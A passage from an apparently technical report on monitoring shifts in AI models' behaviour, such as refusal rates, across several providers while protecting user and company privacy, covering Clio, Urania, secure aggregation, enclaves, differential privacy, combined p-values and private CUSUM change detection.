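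Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it reconstructed the main categories with 94% accuracy. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a provider could easily afford to do this every week. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviors, because it identifies patterns across many conversations. To monitor a rare behavior, a provider would do better to ask a fixed yes-or-no question about every conversation and count the answers.

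Clio relies on language models to leave out private details and gives no mathematical guarantee that they will. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that such protections can leak private information. Anthropic later commissioned an outside audit, which did not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues think the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

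Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) has a formal guarantee, differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published results. It adds random noise when choosing the cluster centers and when counting the conversations and keywords in each cluster. A model then writes the summaries from the keywords alone. The noise makes small topics hard to find. At the weakest privacy setting, Urania's summaries covered 72% of the topics found by a version without the guarantee. At the strongest setting tested, they covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300.

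A monitor with a fixed list of behaviors avoids much of this loss because it doesn't have to discover topics. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg et al., 2026) used Urania to sort 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images, and to answer 21 yes-or-no questions about them, without anyone looking at an individual prompt or image. One question was whether the user had asked to change the lighting.

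A newer Google system, *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), keeps more detail. It classifies each conversation by several attributes, builds a table with one row per conversation, and publishes an artificial table with approximately the same statistics. An analyst could use this to check whether refusals had risen mainly in conversations about medicine, which separate totals for refusals and for medicine would not show. On a public collection of chats, SHIP answered factual questions with an accuracy 12.7 percentage points higher than the best earlier method, but it performed poorly on questions about the order of topics in long conversations. The table describes one company's conversations, so it can't show whether two companies' figures rise and fall together.

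### One definition of a refusal

Providers have to agree on what to count before they combine their counts. Suppose two models each refuse outright in 4% of conversations and answer only partly in another 3%. One provider counts only outright refusals and reports 4%, while the other counts both and reports 7%. If this difference stays constant, it does little harm when the monitor compares each provider with its own past. But if both models become more helpful in the same way, so that outright refusals fall to 2% and partial answers rise to 5%, the first provider reports that refusals have halved and the second reports no change.

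Two classifiers can disagree even within one company. For each cluster of conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged the conversations with how concerning Claude judged them to be. The correlation across clusters was 0.71. The safety classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, and missed many translations of sexually explicit text.

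The results also depend on how the questions are worded. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. The groups wrote questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation. Anthropic kept the conversations and the computation on its own servers and gave the researchers only aggregate results. A poorly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and the mistake was hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The groups had tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's real traffic.

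The five providers would therefore need to agree on one written definition, one prompt and one version of a classifier, probably an open-weight model that each can run on its own computers. Running it every week on the same labeled conversations would show whether the classifier or the software around it had changed.

Even a good classifier is unreliable for rare behaviors. Suppose it catches 90% of refusals and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations. When the true rate rises from 4% to 6%, the measured rate rises from 4.6% to 6.3%, which is close enough. But if a behavior occurs in 0.002% of conversations and the classifier wrongly flags even 0.1% of the rest, there are more than 50 false detections for every real one. A small change in the classifier's errors would look like a large change in the behavior.

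### Adding secret numbers

Suppose each provider classifies a random sample of 10,000 conversations a week, so a 4% refusal rate gives about 400 refusals. Because every sample is the same size, the counts don't reveal how many customers a provider has, and the largest provider doesn't dominate the total. The providers want to know the total number of refusals without revealing their own counts.

Providers can compute a joint total by secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals the total but not the individual contributions. For example, three providers might have 410, 380 and 620 refusals. Each pair privately agrees on a random number between 0 and 99,999, called a mask, which one member adds to its count and the other subtracts. All sums wrap around at 100,000, so a result of −22,274 becomes 77,726.

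| Provider | Refusals | Masks | Number submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 410 | + 71,204 + 15,873 | 87,487 |
| B | 380 | − 71,204 + 48,550 | 77,726 |
| C | 620 | − 15,873 − 48,550 | 36,197 |
| Total | 1,410 | 0 | 201,410, which wraps around to 1,410 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and leave the true total. An outsider can learn nothing about A's count from its submission of 87,487, because for every possible count there is a pair of masks that would give the same number, and all masks are equally likely. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proves that in a very similar protocol each participant learns only the total and what can be deduced from it, if everyone follows the rules.

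If C goes offline after the providers agree on their masks, the other two submissions add up to 65,213 instead of 790, and the total is useless. Bonawitz and colleagues solved this problem in a 2017 protocol for training models on phones, which often lose their connection. Each phone gives the others pieces of the secret from which it generates its masks. If a phone drops out and enough others remain, they can combine their pieces and remove the leftover masks. Five companies that compute one total a week could instead restart the computation.

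Prio (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) uses servers instead of masks between participants. Provider A splits its 410 into two random-looking shares, say 63,917 and 36,493, which add up to 410 after wrapping around at 100,000. It sends one share to each of two servers run by independent organizations. Each server adds up the shares it receives from all the providers, and the two subtotals together give the true total. Such systems depend on the servers' operators not colluding, as Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues point out in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025).

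With masks alone, a provider that submitted 90,000 by mistake would ruin the total, and no one would know which provider was responsible. Prio requires each participant to attach a proof that its hidden number lies in the permitted range, which the servers can check without learning the number. The servers would reject 90,000, but they can't tell whether a number within the range, such as 410, is true, so a provider could still deliberately submit a false one.

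The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has been developing the Distributed Aggregation Protocol, a standard based on Prio's design. It specifies how large numbers of clients, such as web browsers, send shares to two servers and how a third party collects the totals. The protocol also sets a minimum number of reports per total, which protects one browser among thousands but offers much less protection to one company among five.

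### Secure enclaves

Adding numbers this way takes little computation, but *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) notes that running a language model with similar cryptographic protection takes a lot. A more practical place to classify conversations is a secure enclave, which is hardware that runs agreed code on data its operator cannot read. The enclave also produces a certificate showing which code ran.

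Google already uses enclaves to analyze text from people's devices. In the system that Cheu and colleagues describe, a device encrypts the text and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. The enclave receives the key only if it is running one of those programs. A small language model then sorts each text into a category, and only differentially private totals leave the enclave. Google has used this system to estimate how common various topics are in transcripts from its Recorder app. The code is open-source, and a public log records the permitted programs, so outsiders can check what happens to the data.

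The system assumes that the hardware manufacturer and Google don't collude. It doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, indirect clues such as how long a computation takes or which parts of memory it uses.

An AI company and a government have also tried using an enclave together. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied biology questions to test it with. The enclave hid the model's weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic, although Anthropic could read the evaluation code. Both sides had to approve that code, and the enclave certified that nothing else had run. The evaluation took less than two hours.

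Neither asset was secret. The model was GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI published in 2019, and the questions came from a public dataset. Beers and Toner expect scaling up to the largest models to take significant engineering. Monitoring logs would need very little computing power in the shared enclave, because the providers could classify conversations on their own computers and send only encrypted daily counts. Getting five competitors to agree on the code would be harder, since each would want to approve every statistic that leaves the enclave.

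An earlier OpenMined project dealt with data more like chat logs. The French video platform Dailymotion put records of its recommendations on a secure server, and outside researchers used made-up sample data to write code for analyzing them. Dailymotion reviewed the code and ran it on the real records. The researchers never saw those records, but they found that the platform did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Beers and Toner note that in all the deployments so far, the company could refuse any question, so they suggest legislation may be needed where companies are unwilling.

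### Why a total cannot show correlation

Like the pooled CUSUM, a total doesn't show how many providers have changed. If the five providers' refusals add up to 3,000 in a week instead of the usual 2,000, each may have risen from 400 to 600, or one may have jumped to 1,400.

A second secure sum can distinguish these cases. Each provider squares its own count, and they add the squares in the same way, with a higher wrap-around point. The squares add up to 1.8 million if all five counts rose to 600, and to 2.6 million if only one changed. Dividing these sums by the square of the total gives 0.20 and 0.29, respectively. Economists call this ratio the Herfindahl index and use it to measure market concentration. Abbe and colleagues point out that two secure sums are enough to compute it.

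Co-movement is harder to detect from totals. The table shows two possible sets of daily counts for a rare kind of refusal at two providers. The two sets have the same daily totals, and every column averages eight refusals a day.

| Day | Case 1: A | Case 1: B | Case 2: A | Case 2: B | Total in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 7 | 21 |
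| 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

In case 1, providers A and B are high on the same days and low on the same days, with a correlation of 0.93. In case 2, B is high when A is low, and the correlation is −0.97. Nobody could tell from the totals which case was true.

The missing information is in the day-by-day products of the two series. To compute a correlation, each provider first subtracts its own average from each day's count. In case 1, A's deviations are 3, −1, 2 and −4, and B's are 2, −2, 3 and −3. Multiplying each day's pair and adding the results gives 6 + 2 + 6 + 12 = 26. The squared deviations sum to 30 for A and 26 for B, so the correlation is 26/√(30 × 26) ≈ 0.93.

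If the providers also share the sum of all their variances, they can work out the average covariance from the totals, because

variance of the total = sum of the variances + 2 × sum of the covariances

A series of totals can show that all five providers have become correlated, but not which pairs are correlated. A positive correlation in one pair can also cancel a negative one in another in the total. To find the correlated pairs, the providers have to compute the products for each pair.

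Secure multiparty computation is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs. Secure aggregation is a simple case. Abbe and colleagues give a method for multiplying private inputs with the help of a third party that contributes no data.

Take the first day in case 1, when A's deviation is 3 and B's is 2, and let all sums wrap around at 101. A splits its 3 into the random shares 40, 25 and 39, which add up to 104, or 3. B splits its 2 into 17, 60 and 26, which add up to 103, or 2. A gives its first two shares to B and its third to the helper. B gives its first two shares to A and its third to the helper. The product of the two numbers is the sum of all nine products of one A share and one B share, and each party computes some of them:

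- A computes (40 + 39) × (17 + 60) = 6,083, which wraps around to 23.
- B computes 26 × (40 + 25) + 25 × (17 + 60) = 3,615, which wraps around to 80.
- The helper computes 39 × 26 = 1,014, which wraps around to 4.

The three results add up to 107, which wraps around to 6, the product of 3 and 2. A never sees B's third share and B never sees A's third share, so neither can reconstruct the other's number. The helper can't reconstruct either number because it has only one share of each. For a whole series, each party adds up its results for all the days, and the three then combine their totals with a secure sum, which reveals only the final figure. The exchange takes three rounds of messages. In practice, the providers would scale and round their data beforehand and use a much larger wrap-around point.

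Abbe and colleagues designed these methods for a similar problem in finance. Before the crisis of 2007–2009, banks and insurers kept their positions secret for commercial reasons, so regulators could not see risks building up across the system, such as the insurer AIG's unusually large exposure to credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. Abbe and colleagues demonstrated the methods by computing the total real-estate loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo for each quarter from 1986 to 2010, using only masked figures. The banks' data were already public, and the demonstration computed a sum, not a correlation. It shows that the arithmetic is easy, but not that competing companies would take part. A later survey, *Applications of Secure Multi-Party Computation in Financial Services* (2026), describes similar methods for computing joint measures of possible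 losses without revealing individual portfolios.

These guarantees assume that the participants neither collude nor cheat. A dishonest provider could submit a made-up series that is zero on every day except one, and the result would reveal the other provider's figure for that day. A shared enclave could make this harder by requiring each provider to submit one series and using it for all ten correlations.

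### Differential privacy

Secure computation hides the inputs, but the result can still reveal something about a person. If someone knows how Claude or ChatGPT responded in every sampled conversation except one, they can use the exact total of refusals to work out whether the model refused in that one. This is an extreme case, but users can't know what else an attacker may find out.

Differential privacy protects against this whatever the attacker knows. Let M be a randomized procedure that publishes a result, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one conversation. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

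P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

The privacy parameter, ε, limits how much one conversation can alter the probability of any result. A conversation can change that probability by a factor of at most about 2.7 when ε = 1, and about 1.1 when ε = 0.1. Some systems, including Urania, use a looser version that lets the probability exceed this limit by up to a small constant, δ.

The usual way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise. For whole numbers, Liu and colleagues use a version in which the probability of adding x is

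P(x) = (1 − e^(−ε)) / (1 + e^(−ε)) × e^(−ε|x|)

At ε = 1, the mechanism adds 0 with 46% probability, and 1 or −1 with 17% probability each. Each further step away from zero divides the probability by about 2.7. Suppose the published count is 403. If the true count is 401, the mechanism must have added 2, and if it is 400, it must have added 3. Adding 2 is about 2.7 times as likely as adding 3, which is the largest ratio that ε = 1 allows.

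The standard deviation of the noise is about 1.4/ε, or 1.4 refusals at ε = 1 and 14 at ε = 0.1. In the example, a provider's weekly count rises from 400 to 600 when its refusal rate goes from 4% to 6%. Chance already makes the count vary by about 20, so noise of 14 makes little difference. If each of the five providers adds its own noise at ε = 0.1 before masking its count, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 32, while the total itself rises by 1,000.

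Every additional statistic about the same conversations reduces privacy, because the values of ε add up. If a provider publishes 100 counts and wants a total ε of 1, each count gets 0.01, and its noise grows to about 141. That would hide much of a rise of 200. But with a sample of a million conversations, the rise would be 20,000 and the noise would still be 141. Large samples let Tucker-Ray and colleagues publish all their statistics with a total ε of at most 0.04.

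These figures apply to a single conversation, so the guarantee is weaker for a person with many conversations in the data. For someone with 30 conversations, ε = 0.1 for each becomes ε = 3 for all of them together, which allows the probability of a given result to change by a factor of about 20. Liu and colleagues describe protecting all of a user's conversations as an open problem for Urania.

### When there are only five participants

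Researchers developed most of these methods for thousands or millions of phones and browsers. When only a few companies take part, the total can reveal one company's figures even if the cryptography works perfectly.

If only A and B take part, A can subtract its own 410 from the total of 790 and learn that B had 380. If C joins, A and B can combine their counts, subtract the resulting 790 from the new total of 1,410 and learn that C had 620. With five participants, any four can work out the fifth's count in the same way, and any two can work out the total for the other three. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (Kotevska, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness in collaborations between laboratories, hospitals and companies.

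If four of the five providers publish their refusal counts, anyone who knows the total can calculate the fifth provider's count without any collusion. The providers could also reveal a company's count by accident if they computed the same week's total both with and without a company whose data had a problem. They should therefore decide in advance which totals to compute.

In principle, differential privacy could also hide a whole company's contribution. The noise would then have to cover the largest difference one company could make to the total. The table compares the noise at ε = 1 with a rise of 1,000 refusals, the increase when all five providers' refusal rates go from 4% to 6%.

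| What the noise hides | Largest possible effect on the total | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | 1.4 |
| One user with 30 sampled conversations | 30 | 42 |
| One company, if its count must lie between 300 and 700 | 400 | 566 |
| One company, with no limit on its count | 10,000 | 14,142 |

With no limit on the counts, the noise is 14 times as large as the rise. Even if the counts are limited to between 300 and 700, the rise is less than two standard deviations, so a single week's total would be weak evidence. Larger samples don't help, because each provider's possible effect on the total grows as fast as the rise does. More providers would help: if 50 of them went from 4% to 6%, the total would rise by 10,000, and noise of 566 would hardly matter. But only a few providers run the most widely used models.

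The privacy guarantee for individual conversations also doesn't protect a whole company. If each of 10,000 sampled conversations has ε = 0.1, the combined ε for the sample is 1,000, which is no protection. Kotevska and colleagues make the same point about institutions that contribute millions of records. They add that taking part can itself reveal something. For example, if one of the five providers is missing from the total in the week after an incident, the others may guess why.

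A realistic scheme would use differential privacy for users and weaker protection for providers. Masks or an enclave would keep each provider's figures from being routinely visible, and a contract would forbid participants from pooling what they know. Competition law may also limit what they can share. Alternatively, each provider could run its own detector and share only its alarms, which reveals less but may delay detection.

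Companies need more secrecy for some figures than for others. Any customer can already estimate a model's refusal rate with probes, so a company loses little if a competitor works out its refusal count. But the share of conversations about a particular kind of misuse or industry is visible only in the logs. Tamkin and colleagues say one reason providers don't publish usage data is that it could reveal their user base to competitors. Providers might therefore agree to share refusal counts long before they share anything about what their customers ask.

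## Detecting changes without pooling the data, and what privacy costs

A provider can also test its own logs for a change and share only the result. Hospitals have much the same problem. Each sees only part of an outbreak, and many are reluctant to share even their total number of patients, which could reveal their market share or invite comparisons of their performance. In *Federated epidemic surveillance*, Lyu, Rosenfeld and Wilder (2025) developed a way to detect outbreaks without hospitals sharing any counts, and tested it on Covid-19 records. Their method is the closest tested precedent for monitoring AI providers through their private logs.

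### Testing separately and combining the p-values

Each hospital compares its latest count with its counts in ℓ earlier periods. Lyu and colleagues define a surge as a rise in the underlying rate of more than a fraction θ, normally 30%. If the rate has risen by exactly θ, each case in the hospital's record belongs to the latest period with probability

(1 + θ) / (1 + θ + ℓ)

The hospital's p-value is the probability that the latest period would then contain at least as many cases as it actually did.

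Suppose an AI provider classifies 1,400 conversations a week and finds 56 refusals in each of the first four weeks and 84 in the fifth, so the refusal rate rises from 4% to 6%. If the rate had risen by exactly 30%, each of the 308 refusals would have a 1.3/5.3, or 24.5%, chance of falling in the fifth week, and the provider would expect about 76 there. The probability of 84 or more would be 0.15. The provider's data alone are therefore little evidence of a surge, defined here as a rise of more than 30%.

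The hospitals send their p-values to a health authority, which combines them with a formula from meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that pools the results of separate studies. Lyu and colleagues concentrate on two formulas, named after the statisticians Samuel Stouffer and Ronald Fisher:

Stouffer: Z = [Φ⁻¹(p_1) + … + Φ⁻¹(p_N)] / √N

Fisher: F = −2 × [log(p_1) + … + log(p_N)]

Here N is the number of hospitals, and Φ⁻¹ turns a p-value into a score on the standard bell curve. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.15 becomes −1.04. If nothing is wrong and the tests are independent, Z follows the standard bell curve and F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2N degrees of freedom. The authority can therefore convert either into a combined p-value.

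If all five AI providers report a p-value of 0.15, Stouffer's formula gives a combined p-value of 0.01 and Fisher's gives 0.04. If one provider reports 0.0001 and the other four report 0.5, Stouffer's gives 0.05 and Fisher's gives 0.008. Stouffer's formula is therefore better for finding a modest rise at every provider, while Fisher's responds more strongly to a large rise at one.

The hospital data were weekly counts from 769 facilities in 286 metropolitan areas. That is fewer than three facilities per area on average, which is close to the number of participants an AI monitor would have. Lyu and colleagues compared the combined alerts with those from a test on the pooled counts. When they set Stouffer's method so that 90% of its alerts were correct (a precision of 0.90), it found 95% of the pooled alerts (a recall of 0.95). Testing only the largest facility in each area, at the same precision,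 found 62%.

They also used daily insurance claims from 427 counties in 39 states, where the counts were smaller and came from more places. Fisher's method did better there, with a recall of 0.76 against 0.65 for Stouffer's and 0.62 for the largest county alone. They treated the pooled test's results as correct on both datasets, so the comparison shows how little the hospitals lose by keeping their counts private, but not how reliably either test finds an outbreak.

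Both formulas treat a small clinic and a large hospital alike. To correct this, Lyu and colleagues multiply each Stouffer score by the square root of the hospital's share of all cases, s:

Z = √s_1 × Φ⁻¹(p_1) + … + √s_N × Φ⁻¹(p_N)

This reproduces the pooled test almost exactly when counts are large. Weighting raised the recall of Stouffer's method on the hospital data from 0.95 to 0.99, and a weighted version of Fisher's method raised recall on the insurance data from 0.76 to 0.94. Weights updated only every 12 weeks still helped, so the shares don't have to be current.

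AI providers may be better off without these weights. Suppose one provider has 80% of all conversations and the other four have 5% each. If the large provider reports a p-value of 0.0001 and the others report 0.5, the weighted formula gives 0.0004, and the monitor raises an alarm over a change at a single company. That result is right for a health authority, which wants to know whether cases are rising in the city as a whole. But a monitor for synchronized shifts is meant to detect changes at several companies, so it should count them equally. If every provider classifies the same number of conversations, the simple formula gives them equal weight, and no one has to disclose a market share.

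### Whether the method carries over to AI providers

The assumption of independence is the main difficulty. If patients arrive at every hospital in a city at once, the common cause is probably the outbreak the authority is looking for, but a simultaneous rise in refusals across all AI providers may only reflect a sensitive story in the news.

Suppose that in ordinary weeks every pair of providers' scores has a correlation of 0.3. With five providers, the sum of the scores then has a variance of 5 + 20 × 0.3 = 11, but Stouffer's formula assumes 5. A threshold that should give a false alarm in 0.1% of weeks, or about once in 19 years, gives one in about 1.9% of weeks, or about once a year. Fisher's formula has the same weakness, and its false alarm rate rises from 0.1% to a little over 1%.

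If the operator knows the correlation, she can divide the sum of the scores by √11 instead of √5. This restores the intended false alarm rate but weakens the evidence. Five p-values of 0.15 now give a combined p-value of 0.06 instead of 0.01. The correction works reasonably well with a rough estimate of the correlation. If she assumes 0.2 when it is really 0.3, the false alarm rate is about 0.3%. But even a rough estimate requires the providers' scores from many ordinary weeks.

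Other rules hold under any kind of dependence. One is to double the average p-value, which turns five p-values of 0.15 into a combined p-value of 0.30. This is safe, but the providers gain nothing by combining their evidence.

The 30% tolerance causes a different problem when only some providers change. A provider whose refusals stay at 56 a week gets a p-value of 0.97, because its data are good evidence against a rise of more than 30%. If two providers rise to 84 and three stay at 56, Stouffer's formula gives a combined p-value of 0.94, so the three unchanged providers mask the rise at the other two. With no tolerance, the same counts give about 0.005. The tolerance does less harm with hospitals in one city, because they share an epidemic and their case counts tend to rise together. AI providers should set it much lower, even though the monitor will then react to smaller ordinary changes.

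The surge test also looks only for increases, and it assumes that cases occur independently. Refusals that come in bursts make the p-values too small, although Lyu and colleagues note that other versions of the test could account for this. They do not correct for repeated testing, so their 5% threshold would produce a false alarm about every 20 weeks in a weekly monitor.

Sharing a p-value can reveal the count behind it. In the example, 83 refusals would give a p-value of 0.17 and 85 would give 0.13, so a competitor who knew the provider's earlier counts could work out from 0.15 that there had been 84. Both formulas need only a sum, so the providers can avoid this by masking their scores, as described in the previous section, and revealing only the total.

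### A differentially private CUSUM

Weekly p-values also discard the evidence from earlier weeks, which CUSUM keeps. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy*, combine Mei's rule, which adds up the streams' separate CUSUM totals, with the noise of differential privacy. They call the method DP-SUM-CUSUM, and it works as follows:

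1. Before monitoring starts, the operator draws a random number W and adds it to the threshold, b. She keeps the same W until the alarm.
2. At each step, she updates every provider's CUSUM total and adds the totals together to get U_t.
3. She draws a new random number, Z_t, and raises the alarm if U_t + Z_t ≥ b + W.

Both random numbers come from a Laplace distribution centered on zero with a scale of 2Δ/ε. The sensitivity, Δ, is the largest difference one observation can make to the evidence. If one observation is one conversation, Δ is about 0.43 in the refusal example, because a refusal adds 0.405 nats and an answer subtracts 0.021. At ε = 0.4, the scale is 2.1 nats.

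The threshold includes noise because days without an alarm also reveal information. They show that the total was still below the threshold, and over hundreds of days this could reveal a lot about one conversation. But changing one conversation moves the total by at most Δ on any later day, and always in the same direction. A single shift of at most Δ in W could therefore offset the change on all the days without an alarm, and it changes their probability by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). A shift in Z_t offsets the change on the day of the alarm, which adds another factor of at most e^(ε/2). The two factors multiply to at most e^ε, however long the monitor has been running.

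The guarantee covers only the date of the alarm. If the operator published the noisy total every day, each figure would reveal a little more about the people in the conversations. After an alarm, she can restart from zero with new conversations, and the people in the old ones lose no further privacy.

DP-SUM-CUSUM builds on a single-stream method that Xie and Zhang (2025) tested against an earlier private detector in *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy*. The earlier detector needed twice as much noise on the evidence and four times as much on the threshold as the single-stream method, and took substantially longer to find a change.

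Zhang and colleagues assume that the streams are independent, that all affected streams change at the same moment, and that the operator knows each stream's distribution before and after the change. She doesn't need to know which streams will change or how many. With K streams, they prove that the average run length is at least

(1/16) × e^(hb − K − 1) × [(K + 1) / (b + K + 1)]^(K + 1), where h = min(1, ε/(2Δ))

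The important part is e^(hb). Without privacy it would be e^b, so when h is below 1, the operator has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms equally rare. The worst-case delay is at most

b / I + 4Δ√b / (ε I^(3/2)) + C

where I is the information per step from all the affected streams together, and C doesn't depend on b. When false alarms are very rare, the first term dominates, and the delay for an average run length of γ is at most about

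log(γ) / (h × I)

Privacy therefore multiplies the first-order delay by 1/h. If ε is at least 2Δ, then h = 1 and privacy adds no first-order delay. For smaller ε, the formula gives only an upper limit on this method's delay, and Xie and Zhang leave open how fast the best private method could be.

### What it costs to protect one conversation

Suppose each of the five providers classifies 200 private conversations a day, and all five refusal rates rise from 4% to 6%. The first-order delay without privacy is 2.7 days, as before. At ε = 0.4, h is 0.4/0.85, or 0.47, so the delay becomes 5.7 days, still much shorter than the 13 days one provider would need alone without privacy protection. At ε = 0.85 or more, the delay would stay at 2.7 days.

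These figures ignore terms that matter at realistic settings. For one false alarm in 1,000 days, the first-order formula gives a threshold of 26 nats, but the proven bound on false alarms requires about 79. At that higher threshold, the first two terms of the delay bound alone add up to more than 70 days. The actual delay is probably much closer to 5.7 days, because the proofs use pessimistic approximations at several steps. An operator would have to find both the threshold and the delay by simulation.

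Zhang and colleagues' simulations support this. They used five streams and shifted the average of each by 0.2, with 10,000 trials per setting. By the first-order formula, ε = 0.4 should have doubled the delay and ε = 0.2 should have quadrupled it. Zhang and colleagues describe the actual delays as slightly longer than without privacy and the gap as moderate. A second simulation with bell-curve data gave similar results. But all five streams changed in these simulations, so they don't show how the method performs when only one or two do.

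They also tried the method on recorded network traffic from nine household devices that malware had taken over, including doorbells, thermostats and security cameras. A program monitoring all nine devices at ε = 1 acted as the operator, and its noisy total crossed the threshold shortly after the attack began. This was one run on one type of attack, and the researchers had used earlier attacks of the same type to estimate what the traffic would look like once an attack began. There is no comparable archive of synchronized shifts in AI models, so an operator would have to guess what a shift would look like.

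The false alarm bound also assumes that the streams are independent. Its proof multiplies their separate probabilities, so background correlation would make false alarms more frequent than the bound allows.

### What it costs to protect a provider's daily count

A provider may also want to keep its competitors from learning how many refusals it had on a given day. One observation is then the whole daily count, which could in principle be anything from 0 to 200. A day with no refusals subtracts 4.2 nats from the evidence and a day with 200 adds 81, so the sensitivity is about 85 instead of 0.43.

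At ε = 0.4, the noise has a scale of more than 400 nats, while a day on which all five providers are at 6% adds only about 4.5. The first-order delay rises from 1.5 days to about 650. (The delay without privacy is 1.5 days and not 2.7 because the operator now counts false alarms per day rather than per conversation.)

Most of this delay comes from allowing for counts that almost never occur, so the operator can reduce it by limiting how much any one day contributes. Zhang and colleagues use this technique, called truncation, for data where the evidence from one observation has no upper limit. If each provider can add or subtract at most half a nat per day, the sensitivity falls to 1 and the first-order delay to about 30 days. But a day with 40 refusals then counts no more than a day with 12, so the monitor is slow to detect even a very large change.

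| What ε = 0.4 protects | Sensitivity (nats) | Delay without privacy | Delay with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 0.43 | 2.7 days | 5.7 days |
| One provider's daily count | 85 | 1.5 days | 650 days |
| One provider's daily count, with truncation | 1 | 1.5 days | 30 days |

Even then, the protection covers only one day. Over 30 days, the values of ε add up to 12, which gives a provider's monthly total hardly any protection.

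### When no one may see all the data

DP-SUM-CUSUM requires an operator who sees every provider's data and adds the noise honestly. A secure enclave could take this role. Each provider can compute its own CUSUM, so the enclave needs to receive only five totals and release only the alarm.

Local differential privacy removes the need for a trusted operator, because each data owner adds noise to their data before sending it. Berrett and Yu applied it to continuous monitoring in *Locally private online change point detection* (2021). In *Sequential Change Detection with Local Differential Privacy* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues run an ordinary CUSUM on the noisy data, with distributions adjusted for the noise. The formula for the delay is the same as for any CUSUM, but each noisy observation carries less information, so detection takes longer.

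Randomized response, a simple local method, can greatly delay detection. For each conversation, a program has a 60% chance of reporting truthfully whether the model refused, and otherwise reports the opposite. This gives ε = 0.4. The reported refusal rate is then 40.8% before the change and 41.2% after it, because most reported refusals are false reports from conversations in which the model did not refuse. Each conversation carries about 1/140 as much information as it would without the randomization, and the first-order delay for the five providers rises from 2.7 days to about 370 days.

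*Locally Private Parametric Methods for Change-Point Detection* (Yadav, Cadir and colleagues, 2026) proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. It shows that, under strong privacy, finding the date of a change in a finished record requires data in proportion to 1/ε². Halving ε therefore requires about four times as much data, whatever method the data owners use to add noise. Randomized response does especially badly for refusals because they are rare.

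AI providers don't need such strict protection, since a provider has to read its users' prompts to answer them. Users already trust it with their conversations, so only what it shares needs protection. Each provider can count its own refusals and add noise to the daily count. At ε = 0.4 per conversation, the noise has a standard deviation of 3.5 refusals, compared with about 2.8 for the count's ordinary random variation. By a rough calculation, the noise raises the detection delay for the five providers together from 1.5 days to 3.4.

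That is about the same proportional increase in delay as the first-order bound for DP-SUM-CUSUM, and no one outside the company sees an exact figure. The noise adds less delay in larger samples, and with 2,000 conversations a day from each provider, the increase would be only about 15%. Competitors can still estimate roughly how often a provider's model refuses from its noisy counts, but the providers can mask those counts and reveal only the noisy total.

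Homomorphic encryption avoids the need for noise, because it lets a server do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Secure Change-Point Detection for Time Series under Homomorphic Encryption* (Mazzone, Micali and Pronesti, 2026) uses it to find the date of a change in an encrypted record. The data owner encrypts the record and sends it to a server, which computes the date and returns it encrypted, and only the owner has the key.

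In tests on artificial data, the encrypted method always gave the same date as the unencrypted one. On recordings of brain waves, heartbeats and network traffic, both were within about 1% of the true date. When Mazzone and colleagues instead added local noise to records of a million points, the error fell below 20% only when ε was above 13, which is very weak privacy.

The encrypted calculation took between 38 seconds and three minutes, depending on the length of the record and the type of change. For changes in frequency, encryption made the calculation take about 100 to 5,000 times as long, and the longest record needed 49 gigabytes of memory instead of 24 megabytes. Three minutes is fast enough for a monitor that runs once a day.

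The method has other, more important limits. It assumes that a change has occurred and finds the most likely date, so it would return a date even if nothing had changed. It also assumes a single data owner, who receives the result. Five competitors would need a shared key that none of them could use alone, an arrangement Mazzone and colleagues did not test. This kind of encryption would be excessive for a pooled CUSUM, because the operator needs only the total number of refusals, which the providers can compute using masks with almost no overhead. Encryption would be worth considering if the providers wanted to keep even the daily total secret.

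The table compares the methods, with ε = 0.4 per conversation wherever there is noise.

| Method | Whom the participants must trust | Computing cost | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SUM-CUSUM | An operator or enclave that sees every provider's data | Very low | Delay about 2.1 times as long |
| Noise on each provider's daily count | Each provider, with its own users' conversations | Very low | Delay about 2.2 times as long |
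| Randomized response | No one who receives the data | Very low | Delay about 140 times as long |
| Homomorphic encryption | The holder of the key, and a server that follows the agreed steps | About 100 to 5,000 times the usual running time | Nearly the same accuracy as without encryption |

### Finding out which providers changed

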